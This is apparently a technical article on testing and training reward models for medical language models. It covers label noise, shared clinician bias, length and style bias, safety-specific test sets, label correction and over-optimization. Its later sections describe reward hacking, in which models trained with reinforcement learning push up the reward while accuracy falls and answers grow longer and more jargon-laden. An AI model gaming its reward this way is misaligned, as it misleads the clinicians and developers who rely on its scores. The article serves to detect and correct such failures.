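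Errors in the test labels also make reward models look more alike than they are. If the test clinicians are right 87% of the time, a reward model that picks the better answer 90% of the time will match 80% of their labels, and one that picks it 80% of the time will match 72%.

### Random noise and shared bias

In the training labels, random errors shrink the differences between scores. Suppose 90% of careful clinicians would prefer A to B, but haste flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

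0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher, and would do so at any flip rate below 50%. However, the flips shrink large gaps far more than small ones:

| Careful clinicians who prefer A | Labels that favour A after 20% flips | Score gap before | Score gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
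| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 6.91 | 1.38 |

If 20% of the preference labels are flipped, the reward model's scores for two answers can differ by at most ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. An answer with a fault that 90% of clinicians would reject scores 1.05 points below the alternative, and one recommending a lethal dose that 99.9% would reject scores only 1.38 points below. The reward model still ranks both pairs correctly, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. For example, the flips reduce a 90% preference to 74% in the labels, and the developer can recover the original figure by calculating (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9.

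Experiments on general chatbot data fit this arithmetic. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Halving the average score gap required swapping 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for a larger one. The formula predicts 19% for pairs with a 90% preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2% when all were.

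Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors that depend on the content are also harder to average out. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested labels whose chance of being flipped was related to the length of the answers, and models trained with DPO lost accuracy quickly as the share of flips rose.

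The extreme case is a bias that the whole pool shares. Suppose 5% of pairs depend on whether to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with poor kidney function, and every clinician in the pool gets this wrong. The reward model learns to prefer the dangerous dose, and it matches all the held-out labels on these pairs because the held-out clinicians make the same mistake. Measured accuracy can therefore stay as high as ever, whereas random errors would lower it but leave the ranking intact. To find a shared bias, the developer needs information from outside the pool, such as labels from clinicians with different training, or pairs for which a guideline settles which answer is right.

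A published benchmark isn't necessarily a reliable test of a reward model. Ding and colleagues built *Med-RewardBench* on the judgements of three general practitioners with four or five years of experience. Its 1,026 images cover 13 parts of the body, and some of the source collections contain microscope slides of tissue, which general practitioners seldom read. If all three misread a slide in the same way, their mistake counts as the right answer, and a model that reads the slide correctly is marked down.

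The best of the 32 models Ding and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1, matched the three general practitioners 68.9% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often the three agreed with each other, and the researchers don't give an overall rate. If two of the practitioners agreed on 70% of pairs, the ceiling for matching their majority could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, so o1 could be close to that ceiling or well below it. The researchers do report complete agreement on most of the qualities rated in the 84 uncertain cases they checked, which suggests a high ceiling.

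The results for each part of the body are much less precise. Several models scored exactly 76% or 52% on heart images, which is impossible with the 80 cases listed but possible with 50. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 13 points, so most of the differences between organs could be due to chance.

### Checking for length and style

A reward model that has learned to favour long answers can still get a high accuracy score if clinicians usually choose the longer answer. The developer can detect this by measuring accuracy separately on the test pairs where clinicians chose the longer answer and those where they chose the shorter one. Suppose clinicians chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 95% of those pairs and 45% of the others has an overall accuracy of 80%, but it does worse than a coin flip on the pairs where clinicians chose the shorter answer.

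A reward model can favour long answers even if the clinicians who trained it don't. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise still ranked answers by length. A developer should therefore train a second reward model on shuffled labels. If it favours long answers about as much as the first does, the bias probably comes from the model or the training method.

A model can learn to favour preferred answers by their style, even when those answers are medically correct. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, studied models that answer questions about medical images. To save money, developers of these models often use a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while models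 write longer explanations. A model trained with DPO on such pairs got better at ranking the preferred answer higher and copied the references' length, but its medical accuracy stopped improving.

To see which words the training had affected, they also compared DPO with two other methods, one of them their own, by having the three resulting models score the same correct X-ray reports. DPO raised the scores of medical words the most in only 14% of reports, but it raised the scores of other words the most in 36%. These percentages measure how often DPO ranked first among the three models, not how much of its reward went to medical content. Still, the pattern suggests that DPO rewarded phrasing more than findings.

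DPO didn't stall on every task. In the main comparison, it left one model's score for X-ray reports almost unchanged (71.6 before, 71.7 after) but raised the model's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from 70.3% to 79.4%. No clinicians voted in this study either, but a developer who pairs a doctor's signed note with the AI scribe's draft faces the same risk, because doctors usually shorten drafts and the model may learn only to write less.

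To give both answers in a pair the same style, the researchers edited the model's own answer, changing only the medically wrong phrase. Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO gave 64.3% accuracy on one test, compared with 62.0% for pairs in which both answers followed the short reference format. With the researchers' own training method, accuracy was 68.1% and 63.8%, respectively.

Minimal edits are also a good way to test a finished reward model. The developer can change "left lung" to "right lung" in a correct answer, or multiply a dose by ten, and check that the score falls. They can then add three sentences with no content to another answer and check that the score doesn't rise. If the padding changes the score more than the wrong dose does, the developer shouldn't rely on the model, however high its measured accuracy.

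### Testing safety separately from preference

A preference label doesn't show how much safety counted in the clinician's choice. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues studied this in *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer* using MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and rate each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The data contained 18,685 comparisons by 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries. An enlarged version, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), has 26,804 comparisons.

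Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, but only slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. Their Bradley–Terry scores were 0.82 and 0.73, so a clinician would be expected to pick GPT-OSS-120B over Gemini 2.5 Flash only 52% of the time. The two models differed more on harmlessness, where a rating of −1 or −2 means that an answer could mislead or harm. GPT-OSS-120B received such a rating 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

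A serious weakness of this comparison, which Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models didn't answer the same cases. Images of heart tracings, where failures were most common, can't explain the gap because neither of the two leaders was assessed on them, but other differences between cases might. Elhassan and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failures on harmlessness, but the figures they list for 12 models give about −0.06, which would mean the two are almost unrelated.

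A fairer test uses 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both:

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When a clinician rated the two answers differently on harmlessness, she chose the safer one 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues stress that the chosen answer was no safer in 46% of comparisons. In nearly all of these, the clinician had rated the two answers equally harmless, so she had no safety reason to prefer either. However, the clinicians may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, which would make ratings and choices look more consistent than they are.

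The 4% still matters because, in a training set the size of Lyu and colleagues' (7,034 labels), about 280 labels would favour the answer the clinician herself considered more harmful.

Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The safety ratings (accuracy and harmlessness) together scored 0.551, what they call surface features (length, clarity and completeness) scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. They conclude that appearance influences clinicians slightly more than safety does. But completeness also affects safety, because an answer that leaves out the warning signs of a brain haemorrhage is dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily in what they predict, since adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves the fit by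 about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves it by about 0.18.

Length deserves more suspicion, because the winning answers were systematically longer and clinicians rated 49.7% of the longer answers as failing on harmlessness, compared with 22.6% of the shorter ones. These rates are hard to reconcile with those for individual models, which are all 18% or lower, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

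Elhassan and colleagues correct the rankings by reversing a preference label if the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. A developer could do the same with training labels. As described, though, the rule would also reverse a label when the chosen answer was safer but slightly less accurate, so it might be better to use only the harmlessness ratings.

A reward model needs its own safety test, made of pairs of answers in which one contains a known danger. In some pairs, the dangerous answer should be long, warm and well organised and the safe one curt, because a preference for style does the most damage there. The developer should count errors separately for each kind of danger. Failure rates on MOOVE ranged from 0.5% of answers in endocrinology to 38.2% in pathology, which an average would have hidden. The test also has to be large, because a reward model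 that prefers the safe answer in all of 300 pairs could still have a true error rate as high as 1%. Label noise compresses large gaps between scores, so the developer should also check how far the dangerous answer scores below the safe one.

### Correcting labels and retraining

When a test reveals wrong labels, the developer needs to know whether fixing them is worth the effort. The most direct way to find out is to train one model on the old labels and another on the corrected ones, keeping everything else the same. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), using MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that ask a model to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. For the original answers, GPT-4 had extracted the facts and scripts had done the calculations.

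Ye and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audit the 1,047 test answers, and it flagged 26.6% of them. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, which gave a level no living patient could have. In another, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, added 3, 4 and 5 and got 16. A faulty script repeats its error in every case it handles, so such mistakes are systematic rather than random.

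Gemini then recalculated the answers without seeing the originals. Ye and colleagues kept a new answer only when at least four of five attempts agreed, or three if another came close. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. The copy trained on the original answers reached 62.6% accuracy and the copy trained on the new ones reached 71.4%, a gain of 8.7 points before rounding. Training on the new answers also gave better results across a range of training settings.

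The gain is real, but its size is hard to interpret because Gemini's answers were also used as the test key. They differed from the original answers on 286 of the 887 test questions, so a model that reproduced the originals perfectly would have scored only 68%. As an independent check, three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases, most of them without seeing either answer. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the originals in 10. This is strong evidence that the new answers are better where the two sets conflict, but it can't show how much the model would gain on a test marked by physicians.

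Some of the disagreements had no right answer. Many notes described weeks of illness, and the question didn't specify a date. Other disagreements depended on which guideline was used. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. Under older American guidance, they multiplied a methadone dose of more than 60 mg a day by 12, but under the current guidance they multiply it by 4.7. A patient on 80 mg a day takes the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance.

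A developer can adapt this experiment to preference labels. New clinicians relabel the pairs on which the reward model most confidently contradicts the original label, without seeing that label or the model's scores. These pairs probably contain the most labelling mistakes. But if only these pairs are relabelled, the corrections will tend to move the labels towards the model's existing predictions, and any bias it shares with the original clinicians will remain. The new clinicians should therefore also relabel a random sample of the other pairs. The final comparison needs a test set labelled by clinicians who took no part in either round.

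### Having clinicians judge fresh answers during training

All these tests use answers written before reinforcement learning starts. During training, the medical model begins to write new kinds of answers, and the reward can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, a problem called over-optimization.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the classic measurements from 2023, in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against the imitations, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then fell.

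Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 preference labels from a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. By this rule, a developer who goes from 7,034 comparisons to ten times as many would raise the best achievable gain by only about 12%. The developer could also let training move the model only slightly further, by about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

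Even this is optimistic for a small pool of clinicians, because the same model gave all the labels and served as the final judge. The labels therefore contained random noise but no differences in outlook.

Training can also go wrong long before the model has moved far. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about law, tested on 84 held-out questions at three early points:

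| Training step (of 476) | Reward | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.0009 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.0020 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.0073 | 33.3% |

These accuracies correspond to 42, 37 and 28 correct answers, so any single step down could be chance. The final result can't be chance, because on a larger set of 320 questions the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was still tiny at step 45, so an ordinary limit on it would probably not have prevented the early decline.

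A flawed reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. With other errors, quality may fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the errors favour something the medical model can easily produce more of, such as length or confident phrasing. A developer therefore can't rely on seeing an early improvement and stopping at the peak.

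To remedy this, the developer can have clinicians compare the current model's answers with the starting model's at regular points in training, without knowing which is which, and then compare their choices with the reward model's predictions. If the reward model predicts that clinicians will choose the new answers 85% of the time and they choose them 55% of the time, most of the apparent improvement is not real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often clinicians choose the new answers, the developer needs about 380 comparisons at each point. That takes about six hours at 57 seconds each and about 115 hours at 18 minutes each, so careful judgements may be practical at only two or three points.

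If the reward model's scores and the clinicians' judgements diverge, the developer can return to the last version that clinicians favoured, add their new labels to the training set and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

Some of these judges should be clinicians who supplied none of the training labels. If the original clinicians overrate answers that sound thorough, training will have produced more such answers, and those clinicians will report that the model keeps getting better.
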